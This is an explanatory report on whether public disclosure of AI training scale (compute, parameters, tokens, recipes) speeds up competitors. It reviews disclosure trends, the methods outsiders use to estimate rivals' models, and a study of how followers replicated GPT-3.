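# Do public disclosures of AI training scale speed up competitors?

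## What developers publish about training, and why some have stopped

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take a great deal of computation and text to build. From 2020 to 2022, developers' technical papers often gave a model's size, the amount of text used to train it and the number of arithmetic operations the training took. Since 2023, several leading companies have withheld these numbers, partly, they say, because competitors would use them to catch up. Regulators and outside researchers also want this information for their own purposes, so whether withholding it is justified depends on how much the numbers would help a competitor.

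### Scale and recipe

A language model consists of a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. These pieces, called tokens, are short words or fragments of longer ones. During training, the developer's computers run the model on a huge body of text, compare its predictions with the actual next tokens, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The architecture is how the parameters fit together, including the number of layers, the width of each layer, and the connections between them. Most current language models use some variant of the Transformer architecture.

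A rule of thumb ties three of these quantities together:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the rule to a list of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The rule works well for GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. For 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and the published figure is 3.14 × 10²³. Sparse models use only some of their parameters, the active ones, for each token, so the rule counts only those. The open-weight model Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would make the estimate about thirty times as large.

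Scale figures (compute, parameters, tokens, hardware and cost) describe how large a training effort was. The recipe is what someone would need to repeat it: the detailed architecture, the training settings, the data mixture and the code. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gave the scale figures and much of the recipe. The recipe details included 96 layers with 96 attention heads each, batches of 3.2 million tokens, a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.6 × 10⁻⁴, and a data mixture that was 60 percent filtered web pages and 3 percent Wikipedia. OpenAI also shared findings from the work, including that lightly filtered web text tends to be worse than curated collections, and explained how it had cleaned its own web text.

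Scale figures help a follower, a developer that is behind the leader, decide how much to spend. A training recipe can spare it some experiments, and later teams relied on GPT-3's recipe.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

When GPT-3 came out, developers commonly published the scale of their training runs. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists parameters, tokens and training FLOP for GPT-3, for Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and for Gopher and Chinchilla from Google's sister company DeepMind. The largest training run listed is PaLM's, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly eight times GPT-3's.

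In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) broke with earlier practice by withholding most details of the model's training. OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4 was a Transformer-style model, trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. It gave no further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". The report does include graphs of performance against compute, to show that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's results from models trained with a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the compute. However, the horizontal axis measures compute relative to GPT-4's, so readers can see the shape of the curve but not how many FLOP GPT-4 used. OpenAI also promised to share more technical detail with outside parties who could advise it on weighing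 competition and safety against scientific value.

Competition seems to have been the stronger of the two reasons at the time. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the secrecy was mainly due to a "competitive environment". In an interview with The Verge, quoted in Fortune (2023), he instead emphasized danger and said of the company's earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong."

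| | GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | withheld | withheld |
| Parameters | 175 billion | withheld | withheld |
| Tokens | 300 billion | withheld | withheld |
| Hardware | V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster | withheld | TPUv5p chips in pods of 8,960; total withheld |
| Architecture | layers, widths, attention heads | "Transformer-style" | sparse Transformer, no dimensions |
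| Data mixture | five sources with their weights | public and licensed data | broad categories |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later expressed some regret. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that he favoured the idea of publishing more of the company's research when he answered questions on Reddit. But OpenAI did not return to its 2020 practice. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes the documentation of GPT-4.1 and the GPT-5 series as scattered across system cards (reports that deal largely with safety testing), launch posts and product pages.

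### What the Transparency Index found

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023, is the most systematic record of which companies disclose what. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build products. The Index team asks 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's main model, two people score the answers independently, and the company can object. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, which averaged 40.69 out of 100, compared with averages of 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024.

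That 17-point fall overstates how much companies reduced their disclosures. The team rewrote the questions for 2025. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new, only nine stayed the same, and several became stricter. The team also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last place with 14 points. Only seven companies filed their own reports, down from 14 the year before, so the team gathered public information on the other six itself. Most companies scored in both years also fell (Meta by 29 points, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6), but the changed questions affect those comparisons too.

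Answers to individual questions give firmer evidence. In 2024 several companies revealed FLOP counts and hardware for the first time. One of them, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, disclosed its compute (6.00 × 10²³ FLOP), energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of the three. A general turn towards secrecy cannot explain the change, because the company had otherwise become far more open, with its total score rising from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

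Training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics. Companies earned 15 percent of the available points on the properties of their data, such as its size and languages, and 26 percent on compute. IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, raised the compute figure by answering every question, and only they disclosed how much compute the final training run used. The other eleven companies averaged about 12 percent on compute, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney scoring zero. Wan and colleagues point out that developers disclose the least about compute for the models that outsiders believe used the most.

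The 2025 edition is still the current one, and *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (November 2026) relies on its scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a separate annual survey of the field, also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code.

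Open-weight developers disclose more, in part because anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters and inspect its architecture. Many also publish token counts, which is how *ÜberWeb* could compile its list. Meta has gone further with its Llama models, publishing chip-hours, chip type and emissions for each release, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026). But none of the sixteen notable open releases reviewed in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with a full account of its training data. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, finds that for nearly all the models it covers, architecture is well documented but training data, compute and energy are poorly documented.

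### Google's reasons

Most companies that withhold scale figures say little about why. Google gave its reasons in its answers to the Index's questions about Gemini 2.5, which Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* reproduces. On training compute, Google wrote that FLOP counts together with parameters "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" if it also had to disclose the architecture and a summary of the training data, and that the combination could help "bad actors triangulate even more specifics". It named trade secrets as the main risk and attacks through reverse engineering as a related one. Google did not object to measuring compute, and it endorsed the method for counting FLOP developed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. To earn the Index's point for training compute, Google needed to give only one significant figure, such as 5 × 10²⁵.

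Google's argument concerns what figures reveal in combination, as two older models illustrate. Gopher took 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP to train and Chinchilla 5.63 × 10²³, so a competitor could not tell them apart by compute alone. But Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla 70 billion. A competitor who also knows this can divide compute by parameters and find that Chinchilla was trained on about four times as much text. That reveals how DeepMind divided its compute between model size and data, a design decision the competitor might well want to know.

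Google withheld the parameter count and the number of tokens as well as the FLOP figure. With only the FLOP figure, a competitor would have had one equation with two unknowns. The triangulation argument is a good reason to withhold one of the numbers, but it justifies withholding all three only if competitors can get the missing ones elsewhere.

Google gave a separate reason for withholding the model's cost, saying that publishing it "could expose our research investments and product roadmaps to competitors". A rival might learn from the figure how much Google is investing and take that into account when deciding how much to spend, but it would not learn how to build a model.

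Companies may also have reasons they don't state. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies may see their huge investments in computing as an advantage to protect. They also note that IBM answered almost every question despite facing the same general pressures in the same industry, and conclude that much of the difference is a matter of choice. IBM's example is weaker evidence about frontier developers, though, because IBM put the whole cost of its Granite 3 8B model at \$10 million, and a company that is not in the lead has less to reveal that would help competitors.

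### Three effects and one measure

A company that says its figures would help competitors could mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

One way a published figure could speed up competitors is by correcting their estimates of how large the leader's model is. One can test this by comparing outsiders' estimates with the true figures wherever these are known. If the estimates were close, publication adds little. Even a large correction saves a competitor time only if it leads the competitor to do something differently, such as ordering more chips or abandoning a model that is too small.

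Publishing the recipe should do more to make copying cheaper than publishing the scale figures. Of the \$10 million, IBM spent \$4 million on processing data and \$2 million each on searching for good training settings, the final run of the main training phase, and the training and experiments that came after it. The search for settings cost as much as the final run, and published settings might spare another developer that expense. The test is what later teams took from published methods and what they still had to work out for themselves.

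The remaining effect is provocation. News of a very large training run may convince a rival that the approach works, or that it is falling behind, and the rival may decide to speed up its own development. Even a rounded number or a rumour could have this effect, without any technical detail. The effect is hard to test because rivals also see the finished product, and a good product may provoke them whether or not they know what it took to train.

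All three effects can be measured by how much sooner a follower reaches a given capability than it would have without the disclosure.

time saved = date reached without the disclosure − date reached with it

If a follower matches a leader's model after 14 months and would have needed 15 without the leader's disclosures, the disclosures saved it one month. The 14-month gap is easy to observe and often comes up in arguments about secrecy, but it reflects everything that helps or hinders the follower, including its budget, the people it hires and what it learns by using the leader's product. Nobody can observe when the follower would have caught up without the disclosures, so any figure for time saved is an estimate.

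Saving money or compute matters only to the extent that it brings that date forward. If a follower can run R operations a month and a published recipe saves it E operations' worth of experiments, the follower gains about E/R months, provided that computing power is its main constraint. If staff or data is the constraint instead, the recipe may save no time. A published figure can even delay a follower by leading it to an approach that takes more money or compute than the one it would have found on its own.

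## Estimating a rival's model with and without published figures

How much a developer gives away by publishing its scale figures depends on what a competitor can calculate from them and how accurately outsiders can estimate the model without them.

### From two figures to a third

Suppose a developer announces that its new model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and has 400 billion active parameters. With C for training compute, N for active parameters and D for tokens, the rule of thumb is

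C = 6 × N × D

A competitor can turn this round to find the amount of text:

D = C ÷ (6 × N) = 5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.1 × 10¹³

The developer therefore trained the model on about 21 trillion tokens. This total counts repeated text each time the model trained on it, so 10.5 trillion tokens used twice would give the same figure.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains where the six comes from. (Epoch AI is a research group that keeps a database of AI models and their training compute.) Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Once the model is in use, only the first two are needed, so each token it reads or writes for a customer takes about 800 billion operations.

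That is enough for a rough estimate of serving cost. Nvidia's H100 chip, which analysts often use as a yardstick, can perform at most 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, a million tokens would occupy one chip for about 17 minutes. That costs 56 cents at \$2 an hour, which Epoch AI gives as the typical rent. Chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text one token at a time, so 56 cents is a lower bound. Still, a competitor who sees the developer charging \$10 per million tokens can infer that there may be a lot of room to cut prices. By the same arithmetic, training took 17.5 million chip-hours, or about \$35 million in rent, and 10,000 chips could have finished it in 73 days.

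The figures also show how the developer balanced model size against training data. The hypothetical model saw about 52 tokens per parameter. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, a ratio it had chosen to get the lowest error from a fixed amount of training compute. At roughly that ratio, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough to train a model with 650 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) explains why a developer might prefer to train a smaller model on more text. A developer pays for training once but pays again for every token it serves, so a smaller model can save money if the developer expects many customers. From the ratio, a competitor could guess that the developer expects heavy use.

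With the compute figure alone, a competitor can't tell which of these models the developer built:

| Active parameters | Tokens implied by 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Tokens per parameter | Operations per token served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 42 trillion | 208 | 0.4 trillion |
| 400 billion | 21 trillion | 52 | 0.8 trillion |
| 650 billion | 13 trillion | 20 | 1.3 trillion |
| 1.2 trillion | 7 trillion | 6 | 2.4 trillion |

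This is why Google objected to publishing the figures together. But the token count is inversely proportional to the parameter count, so a competitor who can estimate the parameter count to within a factor of two by other means can estimate the token count equally closely.

When OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it disclosed 2.1 million H100-hours of training and 5.1 billion active parameters, but no token count. A rival can estimate the count from those two figures. At 40 percent of the chip's peak 8-bit speed, the chip-hours come to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies nearly 200 trillion tokens. The estimate falls to nearly 100 trillion if OpenAI used 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed, and it falls further if some of the chip-hours went to later stages of training.

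### From compute to an expected score

To decide whether a large training run is worth paying for, a follower also needs to know what performance it would buy. Scaling laws are formulas for this, which researchers fit to the results of many training runs. In the simplest kind, every tenfold increase in compute cuts a model's error by the same proportion:

log(error) = a + b × log(C), where b is negative

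The DeepMind team behind Chinchilla used a more detailed version in 2022, which separates size from data:

error = F + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

F is the error that would remain however large the model. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as it is trained on more text. A developer with a fixed budget can use the formula to find the split between N and D that gives the lowest error, which depends on the fitted constants. As Erdil notes, the best split under an earlier law from 2020 had far more parameters for the same amount of text, and the change of law was one reason later models became smaller.

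The error in these formulas is the model's error in predicting text. To predict a test score, which can't go above 100 percent, researchers convert the score p into log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50 percent and has no upper or lower limit. A straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve in percentages, so extra compute raises the score most in the middle of the range and little near the top.

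Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted such a line to 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They calculated each model's compute with the 6ND rule and took its score on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, with a correction for guessing. Their equation has five parts:

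log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

The period term covers progress that the whole field shared. The developer term covers a company's lasting advantage over others, the "secret sauce" of the title. The model term covers what the rest of the equation doesn't explain.

According to this equation, ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would take a model from 50 percent to about 69 percent, or from 80 to 90. Doubling the compute would take it from 50 to 56. The slope is uncertain, though. It is only 0.47 for the 61 larger models from major developers, which are the ones a follower of the leader would care about. At that slope, ten times the compute takes a model from 50 to about 61 percent.

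Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to compute. They compare the best model of their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best model of their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds, while compute rose about 5,000-fold. By their estimate of how scores rise with compute, that much extra compute should have added 2.9 in log-odds, more than the actual increase. Progress shared across the field raised efficiency only 7.5-fold over the same years.

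Compute is a much poorer guide to any one model. Across all 809 models, it explained 32 percent of the variation in scores, and nearly half of the variation was specific to individual models. Even after controlling for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as well as one at the 10th percentile would have with 41 times as much compute. With the slope of 0.79, if a typical model scored 50 percent, the efficient model would score about 65 percent and the inefficient one about 35 percent, given the same compute and the same developer. On a mathematics test, the gap in efficiency was 186-fold. A follower that learned the leader's exact compute and matched it could still fall anywhere in this range of efficiency.

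Efficiency also improves over time, so a published figure goes out of date. Among the major developers, the least compute needed to reach a score of 15 percent fell 50-fold over the period the data cover. A follower that took an old figure as its target would use far more compute than it needed.

### Doubts about the 80–90 percent

The frontier result depends on GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which they calculated from guesses on the website LifeArchitect.ai. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 gives 6.4 × 10²⁵, about sixty times less. With Epoch AI's figure and the same slope, compute would account for 1.5 of the 2.5 increase in log-odds instead of all of it. GPT-4.5 also scored well below what the equation predicts from the higher figure, as one would expect if that figure were too high.

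Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses are very uncertain, and they repeated the analysis without the sixteen models that depend on them. Compute was still the largest factor, but the best remaining model was DeepSeek V3, from a Chinese developer, which they put at 10^25.8 FLOP. The 6ND rule gives that figure when applied to all 671 billion of V3's parameters and its 14.8 trillion training tokens. Only 37 billion of the parameters are active, and using those gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about one-eighteenth as much. Correcting this would also change the slope, so one can't calculate the new share without refitting the equation, but it would probably be lower.

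Many of the 809 models are also adjusted versions of the same originals rather than separate training runs. The main source was a public leaderboard where 770 entries derive from 211 base models. The researchers left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute such models use when answering. When they included these ten, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than anything else.

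### Why compute has become a weaker guide

Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them to do this well with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at problems. This is part of post-training, which follows pre-training, the main phase of learning from text. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used to take about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. From around September 2024, new techniques made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In the paper's illustration, a developer that would have spent \$200 million on pre-training and \$2 million on post-training could now do as well with \$20 million and \$2 million.

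The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between tests. But it would explain how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 at coding and search while probably taking less compute to train. A competitor who knew both compute figures and relied on a scaling law from 2023 would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

A model's score also depends on the compute spent on answering. The same trained model can score higher if it writes more intermediate steps, so its score no longer corresponds to a single amount of training compute. Erdil considers a case in which a model writes ten tokens of intermediate steps for each token the customer sees. Customers will accept that only if the model is fast, which is another reason to build a smaller one.

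Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's outputs, has a similar effect, because the small model benefits from compute that went into the large one. Erdil thinks OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably made this way. Epoch AI asks whether the small model's training compute should include the large model's, and there is no settled answer.

Even a precise official figure therefore depends on what the developer counts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which sets out the counting method that Google endorsed, recommends leaving out discarded versions of a model and any operations repeated only to save memory. It counts operations of different precision equally and allows approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent. These conventions are sensible for comparing finished models, but they mean that a follower can't work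 out the cost of development from the published number. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training at about \$5 billion in 2024, many times the \$200 million in its illustration, because a developer runs many experiments before it commits to a final run.

### Estimating compute from hardware and scores

When a developer publishes nothing, outsiders can still try to estimate its training compute by counting its chips. They multiply the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that speed the chips actually reach, which is typically 30 to 50 percent in large training runs. Epoch AI gives the example of ImageGPT, a 2020 model that OpenAI said took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for about 2,500 days to train. At 30 percent of the V100's peak speed, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

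For most closed models the inputs are much vaguer. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three classes, with 90 percent ranges that extend a factor of 3, 10 or 31 above and below the central estimate. GPT-4 is in the widest class because its estimate relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and how long training lasted. Its central estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the range runs from about 7 × 10²³, little more than Chinchilla used, to 6.5 × 10²⁶.

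Researchers can also estimate a closed model's training compute from its test scores. Epoch AI takes models whose compute is public, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each of several tests, and finds the compute that matches the closed model's score on each curve. Its estimate is the median across tests. To check the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute one at a time and estimated each one's compute as if it were closed. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent range from 1.1 to 5.

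| Model removed from the data | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ true figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 has the largest error because the model did unusually well for its compute, and the method overestimates the compute of efficient models. If a leader has found a much more efficient way to train, its competitors will therefore tend to overestimate its compute. Publishing the true figure would show them that a better way exists and is worth looking for, but not what it is.

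A test on open models is easier than real use, because the leading closed models may differ from them in ways outsiders cannot see. None of these checks involves a closed model whose developer later published the true number. For GPT-4.5, one can at least compare the methods with each other. The estimate from scores was 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, that OpenAI had used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent of peak 8-bit speed, that is between 2.5 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or half as much with 16-bit arithmetic. Even the lowest of these hardware figures is about twice the estimate from scores, and the highest is less than a third of the LifeArchitect-based figure.

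### Estimating size from prices, speed and knowledge

Anyone who can buy access to a model can observe its price and speed, and both depend on the number of parameters. In December 2024, Erdil noted that OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charged \$10 per million output tokens. The older GPT-4 Turbo ran at about 55 tokens a second at most and cost \$30, and the original GPT-4 cost \$60. Erdil modeled how fast and how cheaply Nvidia's H200 chips could serve GPT-4 and smaller versions of it, and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters. Erdil guessed 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o.

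Erdil says that the GPT-4o figure could easily be off by a factor of two. The estimate depends on how much profit OpenAI adds to its costs and on an assumed 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4. OpenAI's technical report did not disclose GPT-4's parameter count, and any error in the assumed number would throw off the GPT-4o estimate by the same proportion.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to avoid such assumptions by testing models on obscure facts. A model has to store a fact such as the year a minor museum opened, because it can't work it out as it might the answer to a reasoning problem. Earlier research suggests that models store only about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, tested 93 open-weight models of known size on them, and fitted a line relating the share of correct answers to the number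 of parameters.

When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72 percent of models and within a factor of three for 86 percent. For a closed model, the 90 percent range runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate. Li describes this range as wider than the one for estimates based on prices and speed. The method underestimates the size of models that often refuse to answer.

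Li's result is also hard to use in the 6ND rule, because the rule uses a sparse model's active parameters and factual knowledge follows total parameters more closely. Serving speed is a better guide to active parameters, so a competitor would do best to use both methods. It could then estimate the model's sparsity as well as its size, though with the errors of both methods.

### Estimating a company's total capacity

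A data center is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find large sites in satellite images, identify the cooling equipment, and count and measure the fans. They use the fans to estimate how much heat the building can shed, then use that figure to estimate how much electricity its computers draw and, from that, how many chips it holds. They check these estimates against permits for backup generators.

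These estimates have agreed well with outside evidence. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. In the two cases where the researchers obtained the true cooling capacity, their estimates were nearly perfect. Where they had only an indirect reference value, their estimates fell between 77 and 118 percent of it. They had adjusted the model to fit this reference data, so the match somewhat overstates its accuracy. A further analysis suggests that 80 percent of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

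The method can also go badly wrong. It gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, an unrealistic amount for the building, because the researchers had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. As of December 3, 2026, they estimated that their database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. A satellite image does not show who is renting the chips inside, or whether the tenant is training one large model, running experiments or serving customers, so the method can give only an upper limit on the size of a training run.

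Outsiders also estimate each developer's computing capacity from what companies tell their investors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts OpenAI's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 into the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90 percent range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less closely for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. Google does not say how much of its computing goes to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and the range for that laboratory is wider, from about 1 to 2.55 million.

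OpenAI also estimated Anthropic's capacity in a memo to investors, putting it at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Epoch AI uses this number as its main evidence on Anthropic but warns that a competitor may be biased. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only about 42 percent of OpenAI's, which seems to point to less capacity than OpenAI estimated, though cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. Nobody has published the true figure, but the memo shows that at least one leading developer already tracks a rival's capacity without the rival's help.

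Stock market listings have since added to the evidence. Epoch AI's comparison of company spending notes that the Chinese developers Minimax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts when they listed in January 2026. Anthropic's filing for its own share sale disclosed plans to spend up to \$567 billion on computing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to \$567 billion on compute*). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly \$10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with \$433 million for all of 2023. A company that tells investors this much can't hide its overall scale from competitors, although it can still keep the size of any one model secret.

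### What publication would add

For a model without extended reasoning, a competitor can typically estimate training compute to within a factor of about two, and sometimes only to within five. An official figure would remove that error. By the slope that Mertens and colleagues found, a factor of 2.2 in compute corresponds to about 7 percentage points for a model that scores around 50 percent, and a factor of five to about 13. Both are smaller than the 30-point gap between an efficient and an inefficient model from the same developer on the same compute budget. An official figure would not narrow that gap, so a competitor that knew how much compute the leader had used could not predict much better how its own model would perform with the same amount.

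Competitors gain more from official compute figures for reasoning models, which now include most of the leading systems. Epoch AI does not estimate compute from scores for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. It infers only that they probably exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the models they seem to build on and the hardware their developers own, so an official figure would replace little more than a lower bound. The figure would also be harder to use if it combined pre-training and reinforcement learning. A competitor couldn't divide that total by six times the number of parameters to find the amount of text, or tell how much each stage contributed to performance. The split between the stages would be more useful to a competitor than the total, because the competitor has to decide how to divide its own budget and has few outside clues.

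## Copying published methods: what GPT-3's details saved later teams

GPT-3 is the best-documented case of developers copying a published method. OpenAI's paper came out in May 2020, and by September 2022 other developers had built about a dozen comparable models. The case predates today's reasoning models and comes from a period when models like GPT-3 cost millions of dollars to train and developers still described their methods in detail.

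### A study of nine models

Ben Cottier examined nine models, including GPT-3, for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022). Cottier defined a GPT-3-like model as a text predictor that uses all its parameters for every token and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. Seven of the nine met this definition, and the other two were weaker but interesting for other reasons. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the research, working mostly from public sources, and consulted about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

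Cottier uses "diffusion" to mean the spread of trained models, code, datasets and ideas from one group to another. A group can download what a developer has published, replicate a model, or build a similar one with small changes. Replicating a model means training the same architecture from scratch and getting within 2 percent of the original's test scores. Two groups may also make the same discovery independently, in which case what the first publishes does little to help the second.

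The dates in the study show only how far behind the followers were, so Cottier had to estimate how much time OpenAI's disclosures saved them.

### How long the followers took

DeepMind had Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, seven months after OpenAI's paper. A team at Meta was the first to set out to replicate GPT-3 and succeed, publishing its model, OPT-175B, 23 months after the paper.

| Model | Developer | Finished training | Published |
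|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | about October 2019 | May 2020 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | about June 2021 | August 2021 |
| PaLM | Google | about November 2021 | April 2022 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | January 2022 | February 2022 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | about January 2022 | May 2022 |

DeepMind's seven months end when Gopher finished training, but Meta's 23 months end when OPT-175B was published. DeepMind took 19 months to publish, which is much closer to Meta's time.

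DeepMind had also started scaling up its language models before OpenAI's paper came out. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that GPT-3 gave this work an extra push within the organization. Meta's project took only about 78 days from its start to the trained model, so it began more than a year after OpenAI's paper. A better recipe could have shortened the project, but it could not have done much to shorten the delay before it.

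### What the settings and the code were worth

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta built its copy of GPT-3. Meta's largest model has 96 layers and 96 attention heads, as GPT-3 does, and the team largely followed OpenAI's settings, partly to reduce the risk of unstable training. But they used smaller batches, of 2 million tokens, and twice GPT-3's learning rate.

Training became unstable anyway. When the model's error rose sharply, Meta's team went back to an earlier saved version and lowered the learning rate. Hardware failures also forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Zhang and colleagues note that papers generally leave out this work, and they released their logbook to show it. GPT-3's published details saved Meta part of the search for good training settings, but Meta still had to learn how to keep a thousand chips running.

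EleutherAI, an independent research collective, relied on OpenAI's paper more heavily. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) explains that searching for the best settings was impractical at 20 billion parameters, so the team used GPT-3's batch size and chose a learning rate between those OpenAI had published for models of 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The paper gives this rate as 0.97 × 10⁻⁵, which must be a misprint because it is lower than both of OpenAI's values. Anyone who copied it would have trained at about a tenth of the intended rate.

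Cottier tried to put numbers on these savings, with ranges that he is 90 percent confident contain the true value:

| Disclosure | Who would benefit | Estimated saving | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training settings (published) | a team replicating GPT-3 | 8% of total compute | 1–20% |
| Training settings (published) | EleutherAI | 1 month | 0–3 months |
| Training code (not published) | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1–6 months |
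| Training code (not published) | Meta | 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| Dataset and processing code (not published) | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1–10 weeks |

Only the first two rows describe help that followers received. OpenAI never released GPT-3's training code or dataset, so the other rows are estimates of what followers would have saved if it had. In a more detailed part of the study, Cottier puts EleutherAI's saving from the settings at two weeks rather than a month.

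The 8 percent figure is based on guesses. Cottier first estimated that a search for good settings takes 16 percent of a project's compute. This is a weighted average of one researcher's remark that it might be 10 percent and Cottier's guess of 35 percent, with three-quarters of the weight on the remark. Cottier then halved the result, because a team without GPT-3's settings could have started from those of other models. IBM's figures for Granite 3 8B give some support to the 16 percent estimate, since the search for settings made up a fifth of that model's total cost.

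Cottier estimates that GPT-3's published details saved Meta around \$440,000 on OPT-175B, for which it spent about \$6 million on compute. If Meta used its compute evenly over the 78 days, 8 percent of it is about six days' worth, with a range of one to sixteen days.

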